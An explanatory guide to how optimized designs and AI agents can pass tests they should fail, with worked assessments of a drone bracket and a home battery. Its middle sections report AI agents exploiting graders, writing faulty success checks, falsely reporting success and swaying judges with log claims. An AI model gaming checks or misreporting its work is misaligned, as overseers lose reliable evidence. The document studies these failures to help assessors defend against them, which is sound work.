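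An optimizer could produce part of the Celotex result without intent. If it can place materials anywhere on the wall and is scored on keeping both the sensor temperatures and the cost low, it may well put a few fireproof boards exactly where the sensors are. If the maker then sold walls with boards in the same places, the product would match its test but protect the building less than the result suggests. An optimizer that only adjusts a design could not, however, tell customers that the wall passed without the boards.

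A product can also come to differ from the tested specimen by accident, as small changes accumulate after approval. Kingspan's managers knew that their foam had changed, but a firm whose optimizer makes hundreds of changes to a recipe might not notice which one meant the original fire test no longer applied.

The natural remedy is for someone other than the maker to choose the specimen, preferably from ordinary stock, and build the test rig from the instructions customers receive. The evidence that this works is indirect. Kingspan's new foam went through the large fire test in 2007 and 2008, and all four walls containing it failed. Their cladding and frames differed from those in the successful 2005 test, so the foam may not have been the only cause. But if specimens had been required to come from current stock, buyers would have seen those failures instead of the old pass.

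Independent selection also requires an independent laboratory. The laboratory that tested Celotex's wall had procedures for comparing the rig with its drawings that would have exposed the boards. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, it had gradually grown too close to its clients and gave up rigour for financial reasons.

### Signs that a design is fitted to its test

The most useful sign that a design is fitted to a test is a jump in performance just inside the test conditions. Engineers look for this jump by testing a few specimens slightly outside the protocol. Suppose a protocol loads a seat bracket vertically, with a tolerance of 2 degrees, and the service load is 100. The strengths in this table are invented.

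| Angle of the load | Conventional bracket | Optimized bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 155 | 160 |
| 2° | 154 | 157 |
| 5° | 152 | 118 |
| 10° | 146 | 82 |

The optimized bracket is stronger than the conventional one throughout the range the protocol permits. At 10 degrees, however, it breaks below the service load, while the conventional bracket has hardly weakened. Tests within 2 degrees would not reveal this, however many were run, but testing one specimen of each bracket at 5 and 10 degrees would.

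Designs normally perform somewhat worse outside the test, so engineers need to know roughly how much worse to expect. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers behind the diesel road study, said he would not be surprised if a car's average emissions over a trip were three or four times higher than in the laboratory. He said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a 20-fold increase indicates a different control strategy.

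The extra tests should differ from the protocol in several ways. Car B in the diesel study averaged six times the emissions limit on a long trip but stayed below it at a steady 120 kilometres per hour on flat road. A tester who had tried only those conditions would have found nothing wrong.

A jump can also have an innocent explanation. US rules let makers reduce emission controls in some conditions, for example to prevent engine damage, if they declare and justify each case. An assessor can ask for a similar declaration for any product with software, listing every condition in which its behaviour changes and the reason for each change. A condition that coincides with a limit of the test conditions and has no engineering reason deserves a closer look.

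Other signs appear in the design and its paperwork:

- Material sits where the instruments are and does little elsewhere, or the software reads a signal that it needs only to tell a test from normal use.
- The design passed soon after a failure, and the changes are ones that customers won't receive. Celotex's second test came 11 weeks after its first.
- Drawings, delivery notes and photographs disagree with the report's list of parts, or the recipe has changed since the test while the product's name has not.
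- The maker supplies a summary in place of the full report. Celotex prepared an abridged version for customers partly to avoid giving them details of the rig.

For an optimized design, the extra tests should start with the conditions that both the optimizer's score and the protocol leave out.

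## Checking whether the optimizer learns from the tests or helps write them

Even without a published protocol, an optimizer can fit a design to a test if someone gives it the test results. An AI agent that runs the laboratory's software may also be able to change the test itself. The false pass rate therefore depends on how much the optimizer could learn from the test or change it.

| Optimizer's influence | Example for the seat bracket | What happens to the false pass rate |
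|---|---|---|
| It sees no test results | It searches in a simulator, and engineers test the final design | The test conditions determine it, provided the test and the simulator don't share errors |
| It sees results and redesigns | Engineers correct the simulator after each failure and search again | It tends to rise, because the remaining flaws are increasingly ones the test misses |
| It searches on the hardware | A machine makes each candidate and breaks it on the same rig | It approaches 100% for designs that work only on that rig |
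| It chooses the conditions, writes the test program or judges the result | An AI agent designs the bracket and runs the laboratory | It can reach 100% for any design |

A maker can move from the first row to the second without noticing. Engineers who adjust a simulator or retrain a surrogate after a failed test are indirectly giving the optimizer the result. An assessor should ask which test results were used in either model. Those tests were part of the design process, so the final design needs another test.

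### Redesign after a failed test

Suppose a simulator has 100 flaws that a search could exploit, and the physical test catches 90 of them. Half of the submitted designs are gamed, each through one flaw picked at random, so the false pass rate (the share of gamed designs that pass the test) is 10%. Whenever a design fails, engineers find the flaw and repair the simulator. After 45 repairs, 55 flaws remain, including all ten that the test misses, so the false pass rate is 18%. After 90 repairs, only those ten remain, and the rate is 100%.

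Whether this does harm depends on how the search responds. If each remaining flaw turns up only as often as before, the gamed share falls from 50% to 5% of submissions and from 9.5% to 5.2% of releases, assuming as before that the test rejects 5% of good designs. The repairs have helped, even though the test no longer catches any gamed designs. But a strong search may find one of the ten remaining flaws as often as it used to find one of the hundred. Half of its submissions are then still gamed, as are 51% of releases. More than 95% of designs pass in both cases, so the laboratory could hardly tell the two apart by the pass rate.

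*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and factories, describes an experiment that resembles the harmless case. Researchers tuned a robot program on runs that a simulator had confirmed as successes, and its success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. A vision-language model, which interprets images, also checked the runs. In some failures, the object hovered instead of coming to rest in a tray. The model accepted 31% of these hovers as successes before the tuning and 50% afterwards, because more of the remaining hovers were below the tray's rim, where it seldom detected them. Wrongly accepted hovers still fell from 5.0% of all runs to 0.9%.

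Withholding test results from the optimizer prevents it from using them to improve the design. In a robotic endoscopy experiment in the same survey, a control program that had looked sound on recorded data failed all 16 physical insertions. An AI agent then received human-labelled outcomes of physical attempts and, over four versions, raised successful insertions from 2 to 17 out of 21.

More detailed test results can help more. On four robot tasks, programs that an agent revised using only basic outcome reports succeeded 15% of the time on new layouts. When the agent also had camera video and records of the robot's joint movements, the success rate was 54%.

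Details of how the judge decides are less useful, because they can raise a learner's score without improving its work. Li and colleagues describe another experiment in which one learner could read the code that defined success, while a second saw only whether each attempt had succeeded. On 16 tasks, the code disagreed with the instructions. By the code's definition, the learner that had read it succeeded in 51.6% of attempts on these tasks, and the other in 27.8%. When the researchers rewrote the definitions to match the instructions and rescored the same attempts, the rates were 45.0% and 47.2%.

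A maker can therefore tell the optimizer how a design behaved without revealing the exact rule for passing. If the rule is a published standard, the maker cannot withhold it and needs extra tests outside the protocol.

### The best of 100 prototypes

Selection can bias test results even if nobody changes the designs. Suppose a laboratory tests one specimen each of 100 bracket designs, and every measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of s. If all the designs are equally strong, the highest reading is too high by about 2.5 s on average. This is the optimizer's curse, caused by errors in physical tests instead of a simulator. Real differences in strength reduce this overestimate, to about 1.8 s if true strength varies as much as the error does.

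If the required strength is 150, every design's true strength is 145, and s is 5, each bracket has a 16% chance of testing at 150 or more. At least one of the 100 will therefore almost certainly pass, and the highest reading will be about 157.5.

Testing a fresh specimen of the winning design removes the bias, because nobody chose the design for its result in that second test. The second reading averages 145, and the design has an 84% chance of failing. The specimen has to be new because part of the first error may come from the specimen itself, if its metal was unusually strong, for example. The second reading also has to be judged on its own, because the average of 157.5 and 145 is 151.25, which would still pass.

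The selection effect returns if the maker retests one design after another until one passes again. After ten retests, there is an 82% chance that at least one of these inadequate brackets has passed twice.

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they check many models against one set of held-out data. Fresh data would solve it but may be expensive, so researchers have looked for safer ways to reuse the old data. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed adding noise to the answers and revealing little about the held-out data when a model does about as well on it as on its training data. That year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed that a competition's leaderboard show a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. Similarly, a robot-training method in the survey by Li and colleagues replaces the current candidate with a new one only if the new one's advantage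 in a separate set of confirmation trials exceeds the variation between runs.

Fixed quirks of a test rig can do more damage than random error. Suppose 100 small changes to a design make no difference in service, but each shifts the reading on one rig up or down by a random amount with standard deviation s. If an optimizer keeps the 50 or so that raise the reading, and their effects add up, the final design's reading will be about 40 s too high. Repeating the test on the same rig will give the same reading, even with a fresh specimen, but a rig with different quirks would show no gain.

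### A circuit that depended on its chip

Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, ran a search on real hardware at the University of Sussex. The search could use a 10-by-10 corner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock or other timing parts, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, and the tones' periods are about 100,000 times as long.

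A genetic algorithm tested 50 circuits per generation, each described by 1,800 bits. It loaded each circuit onto the chip, played ten half-second tones at two frequencies, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. The best circuit went into the next generation unchanged, and the algorithm bred the other 49 mainly from high scorers. At five seconds per circuit, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

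The measuring electronics responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that just copied its input to its output could earn points. The search got stuck on such circuits, so Thompson adjusted the scoring formula to give no points for copying.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. By about generation 4,100, the output switched cleanly between 5 and 0 volts. Thompson then froze cells to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 of the 100 did. Some of these 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he froze them. He suggested that they acted through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, neither of which a logic diagram shows.

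The circuit also depended on temperature. The chip's case had stayed within about 5 degrees of 31 °C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone became unsteady. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone became unsteady.

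Thompson also moved the final population of circuits to another region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another circuit in the population was nearly perfect there. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again. In later work, the original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

The circuit did the task on its original chip. If it had been meant as a design for thousands of chips, it would have been gamed, because its score depended on one chip at one range of temperatures. It would still have passed every repeated test on the original chip.

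Later attempts to simulate the circuit or rebuild it from separate chips failed to reproduce its behaviour. A simulator can therefore independently check a design found by searching on hardware, just as a physical test can for a design found in simulation. If a design works on the rig but fails in the simulator, engineers should test it on other hardware before concluding that the simulator is wrong.

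### Searching across several chips

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, ran similar searches on a newer chip. One search produced an oscillator that reached the maximum score. When the researchers tried it on three other chips of the same model, two gave no measurable output and the third gave a quite different frequency. An oscillator they designed by hand ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6% of one another.

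Even on its own chip, the evolved oscillator's frequency was off target by up to 100 hertz. The search had counted each circuit's pulses for only one second, which Whitley and colleagues suggest may have been too short. The winning circuit may also have scored well partly by luck, like the best of the 100 brackets.

A search run on physical hardware can exploit its surroundings as well as the chip. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a circuit that a researcher named Layzell evolved to produce a signal at a set frequency. The circuit picked up the hum of a nearby computer and passed it to the measuring instrument instead of generating the signal itself. The same design might also have passed on another chip at that bench, but a test with the computer switched off would have revealed the problem.

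Thompson's circuit worked at the temperatures it had been exposed to during the search, so he planned to score each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Only a design that worked on all of them would score well. He warned that this might not succeed, because the search could not cover every combination of conditions. In 1998 he described equipment, which he called the "Evolvatron", for exposing circuits to controlled conditions like these. *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) continued this work.

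Ten chips may still be too few if the search uses all of them. Thompson's original run scored about 250,000 circuits. If each circuit worked on a random third of all chips, it would have about a 1 in 59,000 chance of working on all ten, so about four of the 250,000 would do so by luck. Circuits in a real search resemble one another, so the number could be quite different. Either way, engineers should keep some chips out of the search and test the winning circuit on those. A lucky circuit would have a 1 in 3 chance of working on one reserved chip and a 1 in 81 chance of working on four.

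The same applies to the seat bracket. If an optimizer searches using one test rig and one batch of metal, the final test should use a different rig and batch.

### What an agent can do that a numerical optimizer cannot

A numerical optimizer, such as Thompson's genetic algorithm, can affect a test only through the design it proposes. Layzell's circuit exploited a computer's hum through its own wiring, but it couldn't change the instrument's settings or the scoring rule. An AI agent with access to the laboratory's computers may be able to change both, choose the specimens, and write the report. Volkswagen's software had to recognize an emissions test to defeat it, but an agent that writes the test program wouldn't need to.

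An optimizer's access to the test matters more than the type of program it is. A language model that only returns a list of wall thicknesses has no more direct influence on the test than a genetic algorithm does.

A bad design can pass just because of which test conditions the agent chooses. Suppose a bracket would break under only one of 20 possible loads, and the laboratory has time to test five. If the laboratory picks them at random, the bracket passes 75% of the time. If the agent picks the five that its simulator rates as most severe, and the simulator wrongly rates the dangerous load as mild, the bracket always passes. This can happen even if the agent follows a sensible procedure and doesn't intend to hide anything.

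Similarly, an agent that misunderstands a task can write a success check with the same mistake. Li and colleagues describe an agent that controlled equipment for taking apart electric-vehicle batteries. With one version of its interface, the agent falsely reported success in 11 of its 13 failures on the harder task, recording screws as removed when they were still in place.

A wrong check can also spoil what the agent learns afterwards. In another case, an agent practising simulated robot tasks had to build its own success detector, which it calibrated on 16 attempts. The detector then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Because the agent stored them as facts, it succeeded in only 4.6% of its final tasks, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in two other runs with the same setup.

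### Automated judges

A separate AI judge avoids some of these problems but makes its own errors. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 failure detectors based on vision-language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on FailBench, a benchmark of robots' attempts to handle objects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector recognizes, so guessing scores 0.5. On assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts, no detector scored above 0.60.

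If a detector with a score of 0.77 is equally good at recognizing successes and catching failures, its false pass rate is 23%. If it recognizes 90% of successes, it catches only 64% of failures, and its false pass rate is 36%. The second case may be closer to reality, because the surveyed studies that report the direction of learned judges' errors show that the judges tend to accept failures. One of the better judges was right at 84 of 90 checkpoints (93.3%), and all six of its errors were false passes.

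The false pass rate can rise further when an optimizer optimizes for the judge's scores. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot's controller on the scores of a learned judge that was poor at noticing when the robot handled the wrong object. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead used the simulator's own record of task completion as the score, these failures rose by 1.6 points, which could be chance. Li and colleagues note that nobody has systematically measured this effect for agents that search over programs.

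An agent's written reports can influence a judge too. Researchers showed AI judges videos of a robot getting further from completing its task, with a line added to the log. The judges changed correct verdicts to wrong ones 10 to 35 percentage points more often when that line claimed progress than when it was neutral. A one-line warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect. An agent's test summary may similarly influence a human engineer who reads it before looking at the broken bracket.

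### How often language models exploit a grader

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected solutions by AI systems, including one in which a system bypassed human oversight of physical manipulation tasks. The accounts show that such behavior is possible but not how common it is, because researchers record surprises and seldom record uneventful runs.

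*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 language models exploited the grading on multi-step computer tasks, such as data processing, that gave them opportunities to do so. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9% across the models. Restricting what the models could access cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 88%, and they completed just as many tasks.

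Stronger search can raise the rate of gaming. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles that asked for a rule separating eastbound trains from westbound ones. Some answers listed the eastbound trains instead of giving a rule, and a checker that tested only whether each train was labeled correctly accepted them. One model gave no such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Across all the models, 458 of these answers came from the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 from the easier half.

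A second checker renamed the trains and applied the same answer again, a test that a real rule passes and a list of names fails. In a training experiment, a model rewarded by the first checker increasingly produced answers that only that checker accepted, while a model rewarded by the second checker produced almost none. Like a test on a fresh specimen, the second checker changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether performance drops.

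These rates come from software tasks and models that were no longer the newest by late 2026, so they may not apply to a laboratory, but they give a sense of scale. Thaman's figures imply that the restrictions cut the rate from about 6.5% to 0.8%. If an agent exploits its access in 6.5% of the tests of gamed designs, and the test otherwise passes 1% of them, the false pass rate rises to about 7.4%. If half of the submissions are gamed, the gamed share of releases then rises from 1% to about 7%, or to just under 2% with the tighter restrictions.

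The difficulty effect could make this worse. A gamed design that is about to fail leaves the agent with a hard problem, so the agent may exploit its access more often with bad designs than with good ones.

### Separating the designer from the test

In one robot project in the survey by Li and colleagues, one agent wrote the success check, which was frozen before another agent began writing the robot's program. The program then had to succeed from starting positions that the second agent had not used, and an independent reviewer examined every recorded run. The brick-robot study at MIT took a milder approach and limited how much an agent could edit the simulator used to evaluate its next design.

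An assessor can look for the same separation in a physical laboratory by asking:

- which files, instruments and settings the agent could read, and which it could change
- who chose the loads and specimens, and whether they did so before seeing the design
- whether the test program that ran was identical to a version saved before the search began
- who decided that the specimen had passed, and whether they saw the raw measurements or only the agent's summary

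Separate agents may still share mistakes, especially if they run on the same model. If the answers leave doubt, a person can repeat the most important test on a fresh specimen, set the load by hand and read it from an instrument the agent cannot reach.

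## Adding protection after the test, with two worked assessments

Even a test that no optimizer can influence will pass some gamed designs. The maker can still limit the harm by releasing the product in stages, monitoring the units in service and recalling them if a fault appears. How well this works depends mostly on how many units customers own when the fault appears.

### Staged release

Suppose a maker sells 1,000 units and none fails in a year. By the zero-failure formula, the yearly failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the true rate is at that limit and the maker expands the fleet to 10,000 units, about 30 will fail in the following year.

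If a fleet runs for a year without failures and then expands, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of failures in the following year is three times the factor by which the fleet grows. The maker therefore has to trade faster expansion against greater risk. The table assumes one failure-free year before each expansion.

| Growth at each expansion | Failures in the next year, at the 95% limit | Expansions from 1,000 to 100,000 units |
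|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 7 |
| 10 times | 30 | 2 |
| 100 times | 300 | 1 |

The maker can prevent some of the 30 failures by switching the units off once it recognizes the fault. At that rate, the first failure would come after about 12 days on average. If the maker then took two months to recognize the fault and switch the units off, about five more would fail. But the maker needs owners to report failures. If they report only one in three, a year with no reported failures among 1,000 units shows that the failure rate is below about 0.9%, instead of 0.3%.

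Aviation regulators also stage a product's release by how dangerous a failure would be. When a twin-engine airliner loses an engine, it has to reach an airport on the remaining one, so regulators approve each combination of aircraft and engine for a maximum diversion time. Under the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, one way to get approval requires at least 250,000 engine-hours of service across the world fleet, though the FAA can accept fewer if other evidence compensates. The rate of in-flight engine shutdowns must normally be no higher than 0.05 per 1,000 hours for diversions of up to 120 minutes, 0.02 for up to 180 minutes, and 0.01 beyond that. The fleet can build up this record on routes close to airports, where a shutdown is much less dangerous.

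If no engine shut down in 250,000 hours, the shutdown rate would be below about 0.012 per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence, so even a perfect record over the minimum period would not quite show that the engine meets the strictest limit. At 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the remaining engine has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of failing during a three-hour diversion. This assumes the engines fail independently, but contaminated fuel could stop both.

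Makers can also replace service experience with tests. The Federal Register (2003) describes earlier guidance under which 180-minute approval normally followed at least a year of reliable 120-minute operation. In 1994 the FAA set special conditions under which the Boeing 777 could obtain 180-minute approval with its basic certification, without that experience. Current rules still offer a route based on tests, which include simulated diversions of maximum length and taking a tested engine completely apart. Another route combines most of these tests with 15,000 engine-hours in service. That much service could show only that the rate is below 0.2 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is ten times the 180-minute limit. If an optimizer had designed the engine, an assessor would want to know which route the maker took, because service experience can reveal conditions that both the simulator and the tests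 left out.

Monitoring continues after approval. ARSA (2024), an association of aircraft repair stations, quotes US rules that set fleet shutdown rates for aircraft already approved. The rates are again 0.02 for up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that.

### Monitoring and recall

Faults in home batteries can take a long time to appear. Tesla sold about 10,500 units of one group of Powerwall 2 batteries between November 2020 and December 2022, and recalled them in November 2025. According to CPSC's *Tesla Recalls Powerwall 2 AC Battery Power Systems* (2025), the company had received 22 reports of overheating, including five fires, but no reports of injuries. The average unit had been sold about four years before the recall, so there was roughly one report per 1,900 unit-years, or 0.05% a year. Even if the fault had been equally likely at every age, a laboratory would have needed to run about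 6,000 units for a year for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Tesla could reduce the risk before it replaced the hardware. Its *Energy Support* page states that the company has remotely discharged nearly all affected US units, which prevents them from overheating. A maker can do this only if the product is online and the maker knows which units are affected.

LG's recall in Australia went more slowly. In February 2021 the company recalled around 7,200 batteries made between April 2017 and September 2018, according to *Consumers urged to check solar energy storage batteries due to fire risk*, a notice from the ACCC, the country's consumer regulator. The recalls later grew to about 18,000 batteries. Recalls also grew in the United States, where the first covered about 1,800 units and the second, eight months later, covered about 10,000, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Fire risk recall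 for LG home battery storage equipment owners in Australia*.

LG then had to find the batteries. ECD Online's *Call to identify dangerous solar storage batteries* reports that some installers had recorded serial numbers wrongly or not at all. In May 2024, around 4,400 batteries were still missing, according to the ACCC. According to figures in SolarQuotes' *LG Home Battery Recall Continues*, 2,289 of 17,768 batteries (13%) remained unrepaired by October 2025, nearly five years after the first Australian recall, and LG knew the location of only 88 of them.

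A repaired unit may also be unsafe. One LG battery caught fire after receiving a software update meant to prevent fires. While investigators looked for the cause, the ACCC told owners of other updated batteries to switch them off.

The German battery maker Senec had a similar experience. Three of its batteries burned within two months in early 2022, and an explosion in one house lifted the roof truss. Senec switched off thousands of units over the internet, then turned them back on with reduced capacity, but more burned. It eventually decided to replace the modules in about 100,000 systems and had converted 43,000 by January 2025, according to heise online's *The Senec case and the discussion about the safety of PV storage*. The company put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of euros, which is at least €1,000 per system.

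The best figures on repairs come from cars. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers US recalls from 2010 to 2022 and finds that major makers had repaired 61% of recalled vehicles by the fifth quarter of the recall. The share repaired was about 80% when makers offered a repair within 60 days and about 50% when owners had to wait a year. It was 84% for recalls from 2018 to 2022 in which the oldest vehicle was at most three years old.

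Recalls lead to repairs on a much smaller share of older vehicles, partly because these vehicles have often changed owners and are taken to dealers less often. Mercedes-Benz repaired only 12.2% of vehicles in its Takata airbag recalls, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls, although a parts shortage also limited the Takata repairs. Recalls therefore work least well for faults that develop with age, because owners of old products are the hardest to reach.

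### Failures that staging misses

Staging gives little protection if a fault appears only after the maker has sold the whole fleet. Suppose a maker sells 1,000 units in the first year, 10,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third, and a flaw destroys 1% of units in their seventh year of use. The flaw causes no failures during the three years of sales, and the first ten or so failures come from the original 1,000 units, when the other 110,000 have been in customers' homes for years.

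The oldest units give at least some warning, one or two years before the rest reach the same age. But in US car recalls from 2022 whose oldest vehicle was a 2015 model, makers had repaired only 42% of the vehicles by the fifth quarter of the recall. If this maker does no better, about 640 of the later units will still fail, compared with 1,100 without a recall.

One remedy is to look for early signs of late failure. A study of knee implants, *RSA prediction of high failure rate for the uncoated Interax TKA*, recommends introducing new designs in stages.

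An implant goes through machine tests, then two-year studies of small groups of patients, then larger comparisons before it goes on general sale. National registries then track the results. In the two-year studies, doctors use a precise X-ray method called radiostereometric analysis (RSA) to measure how far the implant shifts in the bone, because early movement often precedes loosening years later.

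The evidence that this works is mixed. *The long-term revision risk of RSA-tested and non-RSA-tested TKA implants* (van der Lelij, Pijls and colleagues, 2026) compared 83,638 Dutch knee replacements that used an RSA-tested implant with 104,105 that did not. After five years, surgeons had replaced major parts of 2.2% of the tested implants and 2.5% of the others. After ten years, the tested implants had the higher rate, at 3.6% against 3.3%. Dutch surgeons also screen implants in other ways, so those without RSA testing may have been unusually good.

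One tested implant, the cemented Optetrak, reached 9.1% at ten years. Its RSA study appeared in 2004, but researchers did not propose thresholds for judging such results until 2012. Under those thresholds, the implant would have counted as at risk. The maker had also packed plastic inserts produced since 2004 in bags without an oxygen barrier, which can make the plastic wear faster, so patients may have received a different product from the one studied.

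Results for hips are more favourable. *Association of acetabular implants with sensitive radiographic surveillance on revision rates* draws on five registries and finds that hip sockets without sensitive early monitoring had a ten-year revision rate 1.8 percentage points higher, against a usual benchmark of about 5%. This is an association, and makers of better implants may be more willing to publish such data. Early signs matter because surgeons may have fitted tens of thousands of implants before poor long-term survival becomes apparent (Kendrick, 2016, *CORR Insights*).

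Staging also fails when one event damages many units at once. A thousand batteries running for a year provide 1,000 unit-years of evidence about faults that arise separately in each unit, but only one year about shared events such as a regional power surge. If an event that destroys every exposed unit happens once every ten years on average, a one-year trial has about a 90% chance of missing it. Ruling out an event that frequent with 95% confidence would take 30 years, however many units the maker installed.

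Internet connections are another shared cause of failure. Senec remotely switched off thousands of batteries as a safety measure, but a faulty software update could reach as many homes just as fast. The maker can reduce this risk by sending each update to a few units first and by fitting every unit with a cut-off that works without software.

### A drone bracket that is cheap to break

This product and the battery that follows are invented, and their inputs are illustrative except where a source is named. In both cases, half of the submitted designs are gamed and the tests reject 5% of good ones.

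A maker of four-rotor survey drones has an optimizer redesign the aluminium bracket that holds each motor. Testing one bracket costs $50. A drone costs $3,000 and flies for 300 hours before the maker retires it. If a bracket breaks, the drone falls into a field. A design has to pass three gates:

- The laboratory loads 30 brackets from several directions until they break, and each must exceed the required strength.
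- It shakes 299 brackets at service levels for 300 hours, and none may break. Each batch takes 12.5 days, so the engineers can test a full life without accelerated ageing.
- Ten drones fly for 50 hours each without damage to a bracket.

The false pass rate depends on what kinds of flaw the gamed designs have.

| Flaw | Share of gamed designs | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks most brackets in the tested conditions | 90% | About 0% |
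| Breaks 1% of brackets in the tested conditions | 8% | 5% |
| Breaks brackets only in untested conditions | 2% | 100% |

Together these give a false pass rate of 2.4%, so about 2.5% of released designs would be gamed, according to the released-share formula. Most of the false pass rate comes from the last row, whose untested conditions include frost, loose bolts, and vibration after a hard landing. Testing 20 brackets under each condition would cost $3,000 in total. If these tests caught three-quarters of the flaws in the last row, the false pass rate would fall to 0.9%.

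The vibration test cannot rule out failure rates below 1% over a bracket's life. At a 1% rate, about 4% of drones would lose a motor, because each has four brackets. If the maker sold 5,000 drones at once, it could lose about 200, worth $600,000. With a first batch of 250, it would lose about ten. If none of that batch's 1,000 brackets broke in 300 hours, the maker could rule out rates above about 0.3%.

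The optimizer has had little influence on the tests. It searched only in a simulator, but engineers corrected that simulator after breaking 20 prototypes, so the prototype results don't count as evidence. For the final tests, the laboratory takes fresh specimens from ordinary stock and uses loads that it fixed before the search began.

For protection, the maker starts with 250 drones, records unusual vibration in flight and replaces every bracket at 300 hours, so that no bracket stays in service longer than the test lasted. It also registers each drone's owner and can block take-off through the app until the owner replaces the bracket.

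The tests are good enough for this bracket if the maker adds the missing conditions and starts with a small batch. If a gamed design still gets through, the maker will probably lose a few drones. The verdict would change if the drones flew over people. A possible 4% of drones falling would then be far too many, and the maker would need a drone that can land safely after losing a motor.

### A home battery meant to last ten years

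A second maker uses an optimizer to choose the cell layout, cooling and charging software of a home battery. The maker plans a fleet of 1,000 units in the first year, 10,000 in the second and 50,000 in the third. The failure that matters most is a fire.

The assessment's target is the fire rate of existing batteries, which it takes to be 0.005% a year. *Quantitative fire likelihood assessment of battery home storage systems*, by Hölting, Kapse and colleagues, estimates that about 0.005% of German home batteries caught fire in 2023. An industry association funded the study, which relied on online reports and may have missed some fires. Heise online cites an engineer who also gathered cases directly from fire departments and put the figure for 2024 at about 0.01%.

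The design has to pass tests at an independent laboratory, which overcharges, crushes and short-circuits cells, and checks whether a fire in one cell spreads to others. It also has to pass an ageing test, in which the maker keeps 100 complete units in a hot chamber for a year. By the maker's ageing formula, this is equivalent to ten years in a home.

| Flaw | Share of gamed designs | Chance of passing |
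|---|---|---|
| Shows within weeks | 60% | 1% |
| Appears only with age | 30% | 50% |
| Causes a fire in one unit in 10,000 a year | 10% | 90% |

The false pass rate is about 25%, and about 21% of released designs would be gamed. The least certain input is the 50% miss rate for ageing flaws. The gamed share of releases would be about 12% if the hot chamber missed 10% of these flaws, and about 28% if it missed 90%.

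Several conditions remain untested, including years of damp, winters at low charge and household clutter that blocks the cooling. Later batches of cells may also differ from the tested ones. Tesla attributes the Powerwall 2 fault to cells from an outside supplier.

If the ageing formula is right, 100 units without a fire represent 1,000 unit-years and rule out a fire rate above 0.3% a year, which is 60 times the target. If the formula is wrong, they may rule out only rates above 3%. Showing that the battery meets the target would take 60,000 unit-years without a fire. The planned fleet would pass that figure at the end of its third year, when no battery is more than three years old. Even a battery that exactly met the target would cause about three fires by then on average, so the maker has to decide in advance how many fires should stop sales.

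The optimizer's influence is a serious problem here because the optimizer tuned the charging software on results from the same hot chamber. The true chance of missing an ageing flaw may therefore be closer to 90%. The software also receives temperature and demand readings, which differ between a chamber and a home. The maker needs a new ageing test in another laboratory, with fresh specimens, a lower temperature, realistic household demand and software that nobody changes afterwards.

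The maker should choose these protections:

- Installers cannot activate a battery until they have registered its serial number and address.
- The maker monitors cell temperatures and can discharge any unit remotely, and a thermal cut-off works without the internet.
- Fifty units run in a laboratory with extra charging cycles, so that they wear out before customers' batteries do.
- Software updates go to 1% of units first.
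- The maker sets aside money for replacements. At Senec's cost of at least €1,000 per system, 50,000 units would need €50 million or more.

Passing these tests does not justify selling 50,000 batteries. After the new ageing test, it could justify selling a first 1,000, installed outdoors or in detached garages. The maker should then expand only while laboratory units that have aged well beyond those in use remain healthy. This assessment depends on whether a fire can spread from the battery to the house. Engineers can find out in days by setting fire to complete units, including aged ones, and checking whether flames or explosive gas escape. If the enclosure contains both every time, a missed flaw will usually destroy only the battery, and the maker can expand faster.
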